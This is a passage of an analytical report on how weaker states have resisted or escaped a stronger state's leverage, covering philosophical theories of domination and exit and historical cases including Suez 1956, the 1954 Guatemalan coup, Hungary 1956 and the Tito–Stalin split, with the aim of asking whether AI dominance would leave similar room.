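# States that contested or escaped a stronger state's leverage, and whether dominance through AI would leave similar room

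## What leverage and domination mean between states

Leverage between states is one state's ability to change another's conduct by threatening to harm it or to withhold something it needs, such as a loan, a grain shipment, reactor fuel or military protection. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set terms for many others. Some hegemons are regional, as the Soviet Union was in Eastern Europe after the Second World War. The United States has set terms on most continents.

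Some weaker states have refused to comply with a stronger one and suffered for it, some have found another supplier or built their own supply, and some have tried to get free and failed. The eight cases here range from Britain's retreat at Suez under American financial pressure in 1956 to an American order in June 2026 that cut off foreign users of two AI models made by Anthropic. They bear on two claims: that the chance of getting free is what made the existing international order bearable, and that a state dominant in advanced AI would leave no such chance.

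Leverage is easy to see when a lender refuses a loan or a convoy turns back. But much of a hegemon's power is never exercised so openly, because weaker governments guess what it would punish and avoid doing it. Political philosophers developed a vocabulary for this kind of power mainly to describe masters, employers and husbands, but it applies fairly well to states.

### Interference and the power to interfere

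Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is a leading defender of what philosophers call republicanism. The name refers to ancient Rome, not the American party. Roman writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who depended on a master's will even if the master was gentle.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts with interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty counts as replacement, because speaking out is a different option from speaking out and losing your job. States interfere with one another in all these ways. A blockade removes the option of importing by sea, sanctions leave a trade possible but penalize it, and a forged document misrepresents a government's options.

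On Pettit's definition, a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if the agent never does. His example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets the employee say anything at election time. For Pettit, the employee has latitude but not liberty, because every word depends on the employer's continuing permission. Non-domination, the republican ideal of freedom, means that nobody holds such unchecked power over you. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes an image Pettit has used for this: open doors are not enough, and there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without cost.

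The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, equates freedom with being left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example on which the two views disagree. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but barely governs them. The colonists win independence by revolt, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is being left alone, independence has made them less free, which republicans find absurd. Joseph Priestley gave their answer in 1769, when he wrote of the lightly taxed American colonies that a power able to make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

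Pettit thinks people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they are not completely insulated from others. Social norms or the prospect of ostracism can supply part of this security, and among citizens the law supplies most of the rest. Between states, no court can reliably compel a hegemon, so any checks on it must come largely from reputation, retaliation and the ability of others to deal with different partners.

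Pettit applied the idea to states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (Lovett 2016) summarizes his argument that some states may dominate others and thereby reduce the freedom of people living in the dominated states. The weaker state is in the same position as the employee, and this matters because of its citizens. A government may choose its own alliances and run its own economy for decades, but it does so only by permission if a stronger state could stop it at will.

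In Pettit's version, only representative states, those that speak for their people, may raise a valid claim against domination by other states. *The Domination of States* contests this, arguing that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their power to constitute a political order for themselves. This matters for Hungary in 1956, Yugoslavia under Tito and China today, since none of them would easily pass Pettit's test. But the restriction concerns who may complain. Whether a state was in fact exposed to another's unchecked power is a separate question, which applies to dictatorships as well as democracies.

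### Where escape comes in

Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) helps with a question barely covered so far, whether the weaker party can leave. It defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power. The degree of domination depends on how dependent the weaker party is, how unequal the power is, and how arbitrary that power is.

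A state's dependence on a stronger one is measured by its exit cost, which is what it would lose by ending that dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a worker who could easily find another job just as good. The worker's exit cost is low, so the boss probably has too little hold on the worker to dominate them. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) adds that dependence requires only that exit be unreasonably costly, not impossible. This matters for states because almost any state can leave almost any arrangement if it is willing to accept poverty, a loss of heating or invasion.

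A state that breaks with a stronger one loses what the stronger state supplied. It then pays more for a substitute or goes without while it builds one, and the stronger state may also punish it. Together, these losses set a rough limit on what the stronger state can demand. Suppose leaving would cost a government $10 billion and nothing else counts. It will accept a demand that costs it $8 billion but leave over one that costs $12 billion, so a stronger state that wants to keep it can demand at most about $10 billion. The limit falls as substitutes appear, and it may be very high if no substitute can ever appear.

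In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2017) builds a version of republicanism on this mechanism. He argues that the best protection against arbitrary power is the real ability to choose among partners and to leave an unsatisfactory one. He takes the idea from Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Likewise, a country with several suppliers of grain or credit is not absolutely dependent on any one of them, as it would be on a sole supplier.

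Lovett argues that people may accept a relationship that is very hard to leave because freedom from domination is one good among others. Those who cannot otherwise secure food, shelter or medicine may reasonably give up some of that freedom, as undocumented workers do when they take jobs under bosses who can treat them as they like. Governments facing famine or a hostile neighbour do the same, and their consent does not reduce the stronger state's power over them.

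Lovett and Pettit disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett thinks power is not arbitrary to the extent that publicly known and reliably enforced rules constrain it, while Pettit thinks the people under the power must also share in controlling it. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett imagines a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. On his earlier account, the others would suffer less domination, though still plenty of oppression. Likewise, an ally that can read the criteria for a sanction in a statute and appeal to a court is better placed than one facing sanctions that depend on a president's mood. But strong states often write the rules. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, whom Lovett quotes, point out that powerful countries have shaped international institutions almost unilaterally, while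 weak ones have had little choice but to join.

The remaining condition is an imbalance of power, which Lovett had dropped as a requirement by 2022. Andreas Schmidt imagined two perfectly matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other by drawing first. Neither is stronger, yet each lives at the other's mercy. This case matters for counter-leverage, which is something the weaker state can withhold that the stronger one needs. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae sets out the natural thought that credible threats of retaliation keep the other side's power in check. Schmidt's example suggests that counter-leverage can deter a hegemon from acting without making anyone safe, and it works only while both sides believe in it.

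Applied to states, Lovett's three dimensions yield three remedies. The weaker state can widen its opportunities by finding other suppliers, narrow the gap in power by building its own strength, or bind the stronger state with rules by negotiating treaties it will keep.

### The dispute about a benevolent AI hegemon

Suppose one state gains a lead in AI that no other can match, but sells access cheaply, shares the medicines its systems discover and threatens nobody. Critics of such a future say the state would still dominate others, because they would come to need its systems, it could withhold them at will, and nothing outside its own government would stop it. Its kindness would depend on what it currently wants. The republican aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is to make a master less of a master, and giving the master a better nature does not achieve that. Pettit,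 and Lovett in his early work, deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all.

A defender of the benevolent hegemon can reply that this argument proves too much, because most states already live under American power. Washington can shut a foreign bank out of the dollar system or bring its troops home, and its allies know it. They still trade, hold elections and argue with Washington, and many have prospered. So either states can live with this sort of domination, or the word now covers too much to be a reason for worry.

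The second half of that reply touches a known weakness of the theory. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then every large and muscular person dominates the neighbours, and a complaint that applies so widely has little force. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several repairs. One counts only what an agent could do without risking sanctions from others. Christopher McCammon would count only power great enough to make refusal worse than compliance, even when compliance is nearly unbearable. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference, so a hegemon that never interfered or tried to would not be dominating anyone. The other two repairs shorten the list of dominating states without emptying it, because a hegemon can often act with little fear of sanctions and can often make refusal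 very damaging.

The rejoinder is that states have tolerated American power because they can resist it or leave. A government can refuse a demand and accept the consequences, find another supplier, build a substitute, or hold out until the balance of power shifts. Without those options, the same power would be much harder to live under, even if it went unused. AI might remove them. If the best systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a country that starts late would fall further behind each year and never build the substitute it had hoped for.

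This rejoinder relies more on Lovett than on Pettit. On a strict reading of Pettit, a state that could get free only by doing itself severe harm is still at the other's mercy until it does. The rejoinder needs the weaker idea that domination comes in degrees and that an available exit, even a damaging one, reduces it. It also combines two empirical claims, either of which could be false. The first concerns why states tolerated American power, which may have been because they benefited from it or because they saw no alternative. The second concerns whether a leader in AI will still need other countries. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, but that the leaders' own dependence on outside resources and other actors hinders them from turning an AI advantage into dominance.

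### Three meanings of "reversible"

People on both sides of this dispute may say that a hegemon's power is, or is not, reversible. The word covers three different things.

A measure is reversible if the stronger party can lift it. For example, a bank that has frozen a customer's card can unfreeze it.

A dependence is reversible if the weaker party can end it. The customer with the frozen card can open an account at another bank, which takes some paperwork and a few weeks.

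A ranking is reversible if the weaker party or a third party can overtake the stronger one. For example, a baker's apprentice might open a shop across the street and, after fifteen years, have more customers than the master.

One of these often happens without the others. Unfreezing the card leaves the customer as dependent on the bank as before. Moving the account ends the dependence but doesn't make the bank any smaller. The stronger party alone decides whether to lift a measure, so lifting it does little to reassure anyone worried about domination, whose complaint was that things depended on the stronger party's will. The rejoinder about AI concerns the other two: whether a country could end its dependence on the leader's systems, and whether anyone could still catch up.

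### What to ask of each case

This report asks the same questions of each case: what the stronger state withheld or threatened to withhold, how quickly that hurt the weaker state, what the weaker state did in response, and what it lost by doing so. Speed often decides whether a government has time to find a substitute. A currency can run short within days, while a weapons programme can wait years for parts. The weaker state's losses are the closest thing to an observed exit cost, but they include only the harm it suffered, not the harm a government avoided by giving in.

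The fourth question, taken directly from Pettit, is what the stronger state could have done but did not. A weaker state may get its way because it had the means to resist or because the hegemon let the matter go, and the two cases look much the same from outside. The last question is when, if ever, the weaker state regained room for manoeuvre, and whether it did so because the hegemon lifted a measure, the dependence ended, or the ranking of powers changed.

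The cases include Guatemala in 1954 and Hungary in 1956, which both tried to leave a superpower's sphere and failed. Including only states that escaped would make leaving look easier than it was, and would make the existing order look more bearable than it was for states that tried to leave and could not.

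## Britain and the run on sterling at Suez, 1956

In late 1956 Britain sent troops into Egypt against American wishes, and it had withdrawn them by Christmas. Without threatening to fight, the United States declined to lend Britain dollars and kept it from borrowing them from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to member governments that are running short. Britain had an empire and atomic bombs, but it lacked dollars it could spend within weeks.

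### From nationalisation to withdrawal

In 1956 much of Western Europe's oil came through the Suez Canal in Egypt, and British and French investors owned most of the company that operated the canal. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, had counted on Western money for a dam at Aswan. Breuss-Burgess's *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You* recounts that Western governments withdrew the money because they feared Soviet influence in Cairo. On 26 July Nasser nationalised the canal company to pay for the dam.

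Britain and France tried economic sanctions, which did not move Nasser. On 24 October they signed a secret protocol with Israel at Sèvres, near Paris. Israel would invade Egypt, and Britain and France would then step in as policemen to protect shipping. Israel attacked on 29 October, and the Anglo-French air attack began two days later. Neither Britain nor France had told President Eisenhower. The blogger eoinaldo points out in *A War on Two Fronts* that his administration did not want to appear to support one invasion while condemning the Soviet invasion of Hungary that same week.

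On 2 November the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. British and French troops landed anyway, and held the northern end of the canal by the time the British Cabinet accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. Britain did not announce that it would leave until 3 December, and the last British and French soldiers were gone by 22 December. Israel's last soldiers left in March 1957. Egypt reopened the canal in April, under its own control.

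### How the run worked

The British government had fixed the pound at $2.80 since 1949. When holders of pounds wanted dollars, the Bank of England bought the pounds with dollars from its reserves to keep the price from falling. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton 2001) explains why the government kept that rate. A cheaper pound would have raised the cost of imported oil just when the canal was shut. It could also have broken up the sterling area, the group of mostly Commonwealth countries that traded in pounds and kept their reserves in them.

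When speculators suspect that a government will devalue a fixed currency, they can bet against it with very little risk. Suppose a trader sells £1 million for $2.8 million. If the government then devalues the pound to $2.40, the trader can buy back about £1.17 million. If the government holds the rate, the trader buys back £1 million and loses little more than the dealing costs. Every such sale drains the reserves and makes devaluation more likely, which brings in more sellers.

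Many people could make this bet. Harold Macmillan, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, put sterling's share of the world's trade and payments at half (Hansard, 1956). Britain had exchange controls to stop people converting pounds into dollars. *Zombie International Currency* (Avaro, 2024) traces them to the war and to a 1947 act, which followed a failed attempt at free conversion that had ended in a run. But traders who owed dollars could get round the controls by paying early, and foreigners who owed pounds could do so by paying late.

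The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it assumed that markets would take anything lower as a sign that devaluation was near. The floor therefore mattered long before the reserves could run out. Macmillan's figures to the Commons show how the reserves fell to that floor (the levels before November are calculated by adding his figures).

| Period in 1956 | Change in reserves | Reserves at the end |
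|---|---|---|
| January to June | +$265 million | $2,385 million |
| July to September | −$57 million | $2,328 million |
| October | −$84 million | $2,244 million |
| November | −$279 million | $1,965 million |

The figure for July to September, which includes September's loss, understates the fall in reserves. Without the one-off sale of an oil company in Trinidad, reserves would have fallen by about $230 million.

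Britain had a surplus on its current account, which covers trade and similar payments, throughout 1956 and 1957, so it was not living beyond its means. Like a sound bank facing a run, it needed a large loan, quickly and in public.

Dealers had begun to doubt the pound's official rate well before the invasion. A forward rate is a price agreed today for pounds delivered later, so it shows what dealers think the currency will be worth. Daily spot and forward rates, compared with the Bank of England's daily reserves, suggest that the Bank's promise to hold the pound above its lower limit lost credibility as early as July. The Bank's purchases also responded strongly to the price of pounds in New York, which suggests it was protecting both the official rate and its plan to make sterling freely convertible. By November, American officials could put pressure on Britain just by declining to relieve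 a weakness they had not created.

The war also raised Britain's need for dollars. By 8 November Egypt had blocked the canal with at least eight or nine sunken ships, saboteurs had destroyed three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq, and Saudi Arabia had forbidden deliveries to Britain and France. Robert Anderson, a former deputy defence secretary who was working with the oil companies, briefed Eisenhower and his advisers that day. He said that even with every available tanker in use, Europe would be short of 10 to 15 percent of its oil, and that it had about two weeks of crude in store. Europe would have to buy replacement oil from the United States and Venezuela, and pay in dollars. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records his briefing.

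At a meeting on 4 November, American officials called oil one of their best cards for moving the British and French and agreed to "play hard-to-get", according to a State Department official's notes (MacArthur, 1956, *Memorandum of a Conversation*). Four days later George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, opposed any organised shipments to Europe until both countries complied with the UN. The Americans also held back because Eisenhower feared that the Arab states would embargo everyone's oil if the United States seemed to be rescuing the invaders.

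### The Cabinet's decision of 6 November

Macmillan had pushed hard for the use of force. In September he told the Cabinet that he would sooner risk a run on sterling than let Egypt slowly cut off Britain's oil supply (The Spectator, 1996). His senior Treasury official, Sir Edward Bridges, warned him that American support was essential. Later that month Macmillan sounded out Humphrey in Washington and got no promises, but he went home confident. He passed on little of the Treasury's pessimism to his colleagues until 30 October, after Israel had invaded, when he told them that Britain might need American money and should not alienate Washington more than it had to.

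Most accounts give Macmillan the credit, or the blame, for the ceasefire of 6 November. Kunz (1990), a historian of the crisis's finances, checked what he reportedly told the Cabinet against British and American central bank documents and found most of it untrue. He reportedly said that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) of its reserves in the past week, about an eighth of what remained. The day after the meeting, he learned that the loss for the first week of November was $85 million. He also claimed that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had joined in dumping sterling, but the American government's sterling holdings fell by only £4 million in the last three months of the year, and the first sign of heavy selling in New York dates from 20 November. He was right, however, that the United States would block an IMF loan until Britain accepted a ceasefire.

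Kunz believes Macmillan knew the £100 million figure was false, and she rejects the excuse that he confused dollars with pounds. She notes that the only colleagues likely to challenge him were R. A. Butler, a former Chancellor who disliked the war, and Anthony Eden, the prime minister, who was ill.

Some historians take the milder view that Macmillan did not lie about the reserves, though he gave specious reasons for his abrupt change of mind. Kunz's sources for the $280 million figure are memoirs and biographies, and Britain lost almost exactly that amount in the whole of November. Someone retelling the story later may have mistaken the month's total for the first week's. The evidence that the figure was wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that he lied. The true loss was still serious, because Britain lost as much in that one week as in all of October.

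The Cabinet faced other pressures that morning. Moscow had sent threatening notes that hinted at rocket attacks. The Commons heard on 5 November that the General Assembly had passed three resolutions, including a Canadian one for an international force (Hansard, 1956). Britain could hand over to that force. Breuss-Burgess argues that historians who attribute everything to American pressure have undervalued the UN and the IMF as independent actors. Eden wrote in his memoirs that the run on the pound was a greater danger than the Soviet threats, although a prime minister might more readily admit to yielding to the currency markets than to Moscow.

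The withdrawal is a better test of what financial pressure could do than the ceasefire, which had too many causes to separate with confidence. By mid-November the British and French were citing Soviet moves in the Middle East as a reason for Washington to help them, so fear of Moscow was no longer an obvious reason to leave. The UN's demand had not changed since 2 November. The main change between the ceasefire and the withdrawal was the fall in Britain's reserves.

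### Four more weeks

Macmillan thought a ceasefire would release the money and that British troops could stay in Egypt while the governments bargained over the canal, but American officials wanted the troops out. Eisenhower put off a visit by Eden and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet. On 13 November he suggested that American embassies talk to both governments about the help that would follow a satisfactory settlement, as the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956) shows.

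Macmillan next approached the American ambassador in London. According to *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Aldrich, 1956), he hoped to borrow about $600 million against American securities that the British government owned, and another $400 million or $500 million from the IMF. He suggested that British forces might start to leave as UN troops arrived, provided that the UN force protected the canal. Washington gave its ambassador nothing new to offer. On 22 November Macmillan wrote directly to Humphrey. In *Suez and the United States* (Macmillan, 1956), he pleaded that an economic disaster for the free world would be "a major victory for the communists" and that only speed could prevent it. Humphrey replied that support would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

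On 4 December Macmillan had to publish the November reserve figures, which would show that reserves had fallen below the $2 billion floor. Three days earlier, according to The National Archives' *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (1956), he forecast a further net loss of at least $300 million in December, including $250 million in debt payments already due. He saw no prospect of real improvement without normal relations with the United States. At the same meeting, ministers worked on the statement announcing withdrawal and agreed that it should end on a "positive note of successful achievement".

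Britain announced the withdrawal on 3 December. Humphrey met Macmillan's envoys the same day and repeated that he could not back a large IMF operation, then astonished them by proposing one himself. He suggested that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange a standby, meaning a right to draw later, for another $739 million. The $1.3 billion total was Britain's whole quota at the Fund and more than double what Macmillan had hoped to get from it. Humphrey wanted a sum big enough to convince speculators that they would lose.

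IMF rules forbade lending to finance a large and sustained outflow of capital, which Britain was suffering, but the Fund's board approved the request on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining. The American government's Export-Import Bank was to lend more against Britain's securities, and the US Treasury promised to ask Congress to let Britain skip roughly $82 million of interest due that month. The terms were mild, and Macmillan told the Commons that Britain would pay an average of 1.52 percent a year on the IMF money if it kept it for three years (Hansard, 1956).

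Britain could have held out for longer. Macmillan valued the government's American securities at between $750 million and $1 billion, and he chose to borrow against most of them instead of selling them. The government could also have let the pound fall, but it preferred to leave Egypt rather than accept more expensive oil, higher inflation and perhaps the end of the sterling area. Those losses were Britain's exit cost, and they would have been much larger than the cost of the war. The armed services spent about £25 million ($70 million) extra, according to an estimate in Hansard (1959). That was a quarter of what the reserves lost in November alone.

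The United States used only some of its power, mostly by withholding help. There is no sign that it sold sterling to speed up the run, and it never cut off the oil that American companies were already selling to Britain. On Pettit's definition, it is doubtful that refusing to lend one's own money counts as interference, because the borrower loses nothing it already had. Blocking Britain at the IMF is a clearer case, because a member could normally draw part of its quota almost as of right, and Washington made Britain's access to that money depend on obedience.

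### Why France was less exposed

France defied the same resolution and suffered no comparable run. Few foreigners held francs as a reserve, and holders could not freely change them into dollars, so speculators had little to attack. France had also agreed a standby arrangement with the IMF in October, before the invasion. Humphrey told the National Security Council on 8 November that the French had come over about three weeks earlier and arranged to take out all they could. Macmillan took no such step in October, although Britain's reserves were already slowly falling. Harold Wilson, for the opposition, told him on 4 December that even an application three weeks earlier might have stopped some of the speculation.

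The IMF lent to all four combatants over nine months, providing $858 million in drawings and $738 million in standby credit. For Egypt, Israel and France these were ordinary loans to cover gaps in their foreign payments. Egypt drew on its quota in September, and the Fund's management planned to call the transaction routine if the press asked.

A state that has protected itself against leverage can still depend on a partner that has not, as France did at Suez. French and British troops were under a joint command led by a British officer, and when the Cabinet in London decided to stop, France could hardly go on alone, despite the precautions it had taken.

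### Closer to Washington

Eden resigned in January 1957 and Macmillan succeeded him. The day before Eden resigned, Macmillan told the Cabinet during a discussion of the economy that "Suez hasn't changed situation – but it has revealed it", in the shorthand of The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes* (1957). He then listed £27 billion of debt and the costs of defence and social services. France concluded from Suez that it needed to depend less on the United States, and went on to build its own bomb and leave NATO's military command. Britain could have drawn the same conclusion, but Macmillan set about repairing relations with Eisenhower instead.

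In return, he got a Mutual Defence Agreement, signed in July 1958, that let Britain and the United States exchange information on nuclear weapon design again. Congress had ended the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, even with the British, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Suez was one reason for the agreement. Another was the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which had made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies.

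The United States lifted its block on the money within a day of Britain's promise to leave, but Britain's dependence lasted much longer. The pound stayed at $2.80 and foreigners went on holding it as a reserve, so the Bank of England was still open to the same kind of attack. Further sterling crises in the 1960s sent Britain back to the IMF. From 1958, Britain's nuclear weapons programme also relied on American help.

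## Guatemala, Hungary and Yugoslavia: leaving a superpower's sphere, 1948 to 1956

Britain had to give up a war at Suez, but nobody tried to replace its government. Smaller states inside a superpower's sphere ran that risk. Guatemala, Hungary and Yugoslavia each defied the power that dominated their region. A CIA operation brought down Guatemala's president in 1954, and the Soviet army crushed Hungary's revolution in 1956. Yugoslavia, which Stalin had tried to make obey him in 1948, stayed independent despite a blockade and the threat of invasion.

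### Guatemala: an army turned against its president

Jacobo Árbenz, an army officer, won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950. United Fruit, an American company, grew bananas there for export and controlled the main railway and the Atlantic port. Árbenz planned a highway to the Atlantic, a public port and a power station to compete with American firms. He kept Guatemala's ties with the United States, but these projects would have made those ties easier to break.

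Árbenz's land reform law of June 1952 let the government take uncultivated land on large estates and give it to peasants. The government paid the owners in 25-year bonds, based on the value they had declared for tax. United Fruit had left most of its land idle and declared a low value for it. The government offered about $600,000 for one large block, while the State Department demanded almost $16 million on the company's behalf. Some 100,000 families received land within two years.

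Historians still argue about whether Washington was protecting a company or fighting Communism. Fandom's *1954 Guatemalan coup d'état* quotes a 1951 State Department document that supports the first view. In it, the department predicted that if economic sanctions worked in Guatemala, every country in Latin America would treat American business better.

Other evidence favours the second view. In January 1952, five months before the land reform, CIA headquarters asked one of its stations for a firm list of leading Communists, according to a cable that The New York Times (2020) reprinted. A few weeks before the coup, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that Communist infiltration would remain a problem even if United Fruit got a gold piece for every banana (The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). Dulles's old law firm had worked for the company, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the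 Justice Department sued United Fruit as a monopoly within days of Árbenz's fall, which would be odd if the coup had been mainly for the company's benefit.

Communists held a handful of seats in Guatemala's Congress and no cabinet posts, but they helped design and run the land reform, and Árbenz listened to them. According to the State Department's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*, his ambassador, Guillermo Toriello, warned Dean Acheson, Dulles's predecessor, that the opposition was using anti-Communism as a cloak. The reform's popularity also worried Washington. Another passage that Fandom quotes, from a history of the coup, calls the reform a powerful propaganda weapon with a strong appeal in neighbouring countries. If so, the company's grievance and the fear of Communism were hard to separate, because the reform that took United Fruit's land might also spread.

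President Eisenhower's administration approved the CIA operation PBSUCCESS in August 1953. The agency armed and paid a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, a former colonel. They were too few to defeat Guatemala's army of several thousand, so the CIA set out to convince the army's officers that the United States backed the exiles and would not let Árbenz stay in power. The State Department's official history of the period, published in 1983, left out the agency's role, and the State Department (2003) corrected this with a volume of declassified papers.

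The United States first tried to isolate Árbenz diplomatically. At a conference in Caracas in March 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles won a resolution against Communism in the Americas by 17 votes to 1, with Guatemala opposed. Washington had long refused to sell Guatemala weapons, so Árbenz bought a shipload from Czechoslovakia, which arrived in May. The United States presented the cargo as proof of Soviet ambitions, sent arms to Guatemala's neighbours and had its navy stop ships bound for Guatemala.

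A CIA radio station that pretended to broadcast from inside Guatemala reported a growing rebellion. After an air force officer defected, Árbenz grounded his own planes for fear that other pilots would follow. The agency also considered killing people. In a cable of 30 May, reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, a CIA station asked for the names of four people who had come up for "early eradication". The declassified files contain no evidence that the agency carried out such killings.

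Castillo Armas crossed the border on 18 June, but a small garrison beat one of his columns, and police and dockworkers beat another. Eisenhower approved replacement aircraft, whose raids did little physical damage. But the officers at Zacapa, where Árbenz had sent his best troops, would not attack, because they expected American forces to intervene if they won. When Árbenz ordered the army to arm civilians, its commanders refused. He resigned on 27 June.

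The officers guessed that Eisenhower would send the marines and acted on that guess, so he never had to decide whether to send them. Their guess was reasonable, since American troops had landed repeatedly in the region earlier in the century.

Castillo Armas soon became president and returned most of the land to its former owners. The New York Times reports that more than three decades of civil conflict and repression followed the coup, and that hundreds of thousands of Guatemalans were killed. The army and its allies held power for most of that time. An elected civilian took office in 1986. The civil war, which had begun in 1960, ended with a peace agreement in December 1996, 42 years after Árbenz resigned.

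### Hungary: two decisions in two days

Hungary had less room than Guatemala because Soviet troops were already stationed there and it belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. In 1953 Soviet leaders summoned Hungary's rulers to Moscow and ordered them to make Imre Nagy, a reforming Communist, prime minister. In 1955 they had him removed.

On 23 October 1956 several hundred thousand people gathered in Budapest to demand independence and democracy. State security forces fired on an unarmed crowd outside the radio station, and a rebellion began. Soviet leaders sent in troops that night, though one of them, Anastas Mikoyan, objected that the Hungarians could restore order themselves. In the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*, Harvard historian Mark Kramer puts the force at about 31,500 soldiers and 1,130 tanks. The tanks entered narrow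 streets without enough infantry to protect them, and youths attacked them with petrol bombs. The fighting spread, and Imre Nagy returned as prime minister.

On 28 October the government declared a ceasefire and began demanding that Soviet troops leave the country. The troops started to pull out of Budapest. Two days later Nagy restored a multi-party system.

That same day, 30 October, the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, unanimously chose to negotiate with Hungary, a larger concession than expected. Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took the only known notes made at the time. *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (Malin, 1956) records that Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, saw two options, either to occupy Hungary or to withdraw and negotiate. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, said that the troops should leave Budapest and, if necessary,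 the whole country.

The Soviet leadership changed its mind the next day. British and French aircraft had begun bombing Egypt, a Soviet ally, and Khrushchev said that if Soviet troops left Hungary, the West would see it as weakness and go on the offensive. Malin's summary records him as saying, "To Egypt they will then add Hungary". He added that his own party would not accept a withdrawal, and that there would be no large-scale war. Maksim Saburov objected that an invasion would vindicate NATO, but he later agreed to it.

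Kramer finds other reasons in Soviet and East European archives. On 30 October a mob stormed the Communist Party's Budapest headquarters and killed captured security men, and the crews of Hungarian tanks sent to defend the building changed sides. Students were demonstrating in Romania, and the Presidium feared that Czechoslovakia would collapse next. Kramer thinks the Soviet leaders would have invaded even without Suez, though Suez made them act sooner. These reasons are hard to rank from Malin's notes, which are brief and record what rivals for power chose to say in front of one another.

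Nagy declared Hungary neutral and took it out of the Warsaw Pact on 1 November, when Soviet troops were already on the move. The Presidium had decided to invade the day before, so the declaration cannot have caused that decision. His wish to leave the pact may have contributed to it, however, because he had raised the matter with Mikoyan and another Soviet envoy on 30 October.

Poland had had its own crisis a few days earlier, and Moscow let the new Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, govern more independently at home. Gomułka promised to keep Poland in the Warsaw Pact and let Soviet troops stay. Polish security troops were also ready to fight. Khrushchev remarked that it would be easy to find a reason for a conflict with Poland but hard to end one. So the Soviet leaders tolerated some independence inside the alliance, at least when denying it risked a serious conflict.

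The invasion began early on 4 November. Nagy had appealed to the United Nations, but the United States forbade NATO forces to do anything provocative. Without outside help he was reluctant to order his army into a battle it would lose, and Soviet units disarmed most Hungarian soldiers in their barracks. Some officers and civilians fought on. In *Voice in the Wilderness*, Peter Unwin, a former British ambassador to Hungary, dates the end of the military campaign to 11 November. Workers' councils then continued political resistance, as Rubicon's *Reprisals in Hungary 1956* describes.

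Casualty counts differ. The reference publisher EBSCO gives about 3,000 Hungarian deaths. *The Hungarian Revolution and Freedom Fight of 1956* (Hungarian Central Statistical Office, 2024) reports that hospitals and clinics had treated about 13,000 wounded people by the end of November. Kramer's figure of roughly 22,000 Hungarians dead or wounded exceeds those two counts combined, perhaps because some of the wounded avoided hospitals. Nearly 2,300 Soviet soldiers were also killed or wounded. The Statistical Office estimates that 150,000 people had left Hungary by the end of the year.

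Moscow installed János Kádár, who had sat in Nagy's cabinet and voted for neutrality. Over the next two years his government arrested more than 100,000 people and executed as many as 600, including Nagy. Kádár later loosened economic controls, but Hungary stayed in the Warsaw Pact. It held free elections in 1990, and the last Soviet troops left in June 1991, almost 35 years after the invasion. Soviet power was collapsing by then, and Hungary had contributed little to that change in the balance of power.

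### Yugoslavia: expulsion, blockade and a second patron

Stalin began the break with Yugoslavia. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, was a loyal Communist who had come to power leading his own partisan army in the Second World War. He helped Communist rebels in Greece after Moscow had lost interest in them, and he discussed a union with Bulgaria without asking permission. On 28 June 1948 the Cominform, a body that coordinated Europe's Communist parties, announced that it had expelled the Yugoslav party. Khrushchev later said Stalin had boasted that he only had to shake his little finger and Tito would be gone.

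Stalin's main economic weapon was trade. Yugoslavia had relied on the Soviet bloc for oil, coal, machinery and technical help, and trade between them was worth an estimated $200 million in 1948. The CIA's *The Yugoslav Dilemma* (1949) reported that the Soviet Union planned to cut its own trade with Yugoslavia to an eighth of its 1948 level in 1949. Romania, Hungary and Albania had stopped sending oil, and Poland and Czechoslovakia were holding back coal and heavy machinery. According to *The Tito-Stalin Split 70 Years After* (Jakovina and Previšić, 2020), the boycott was total by the summer of 1949.

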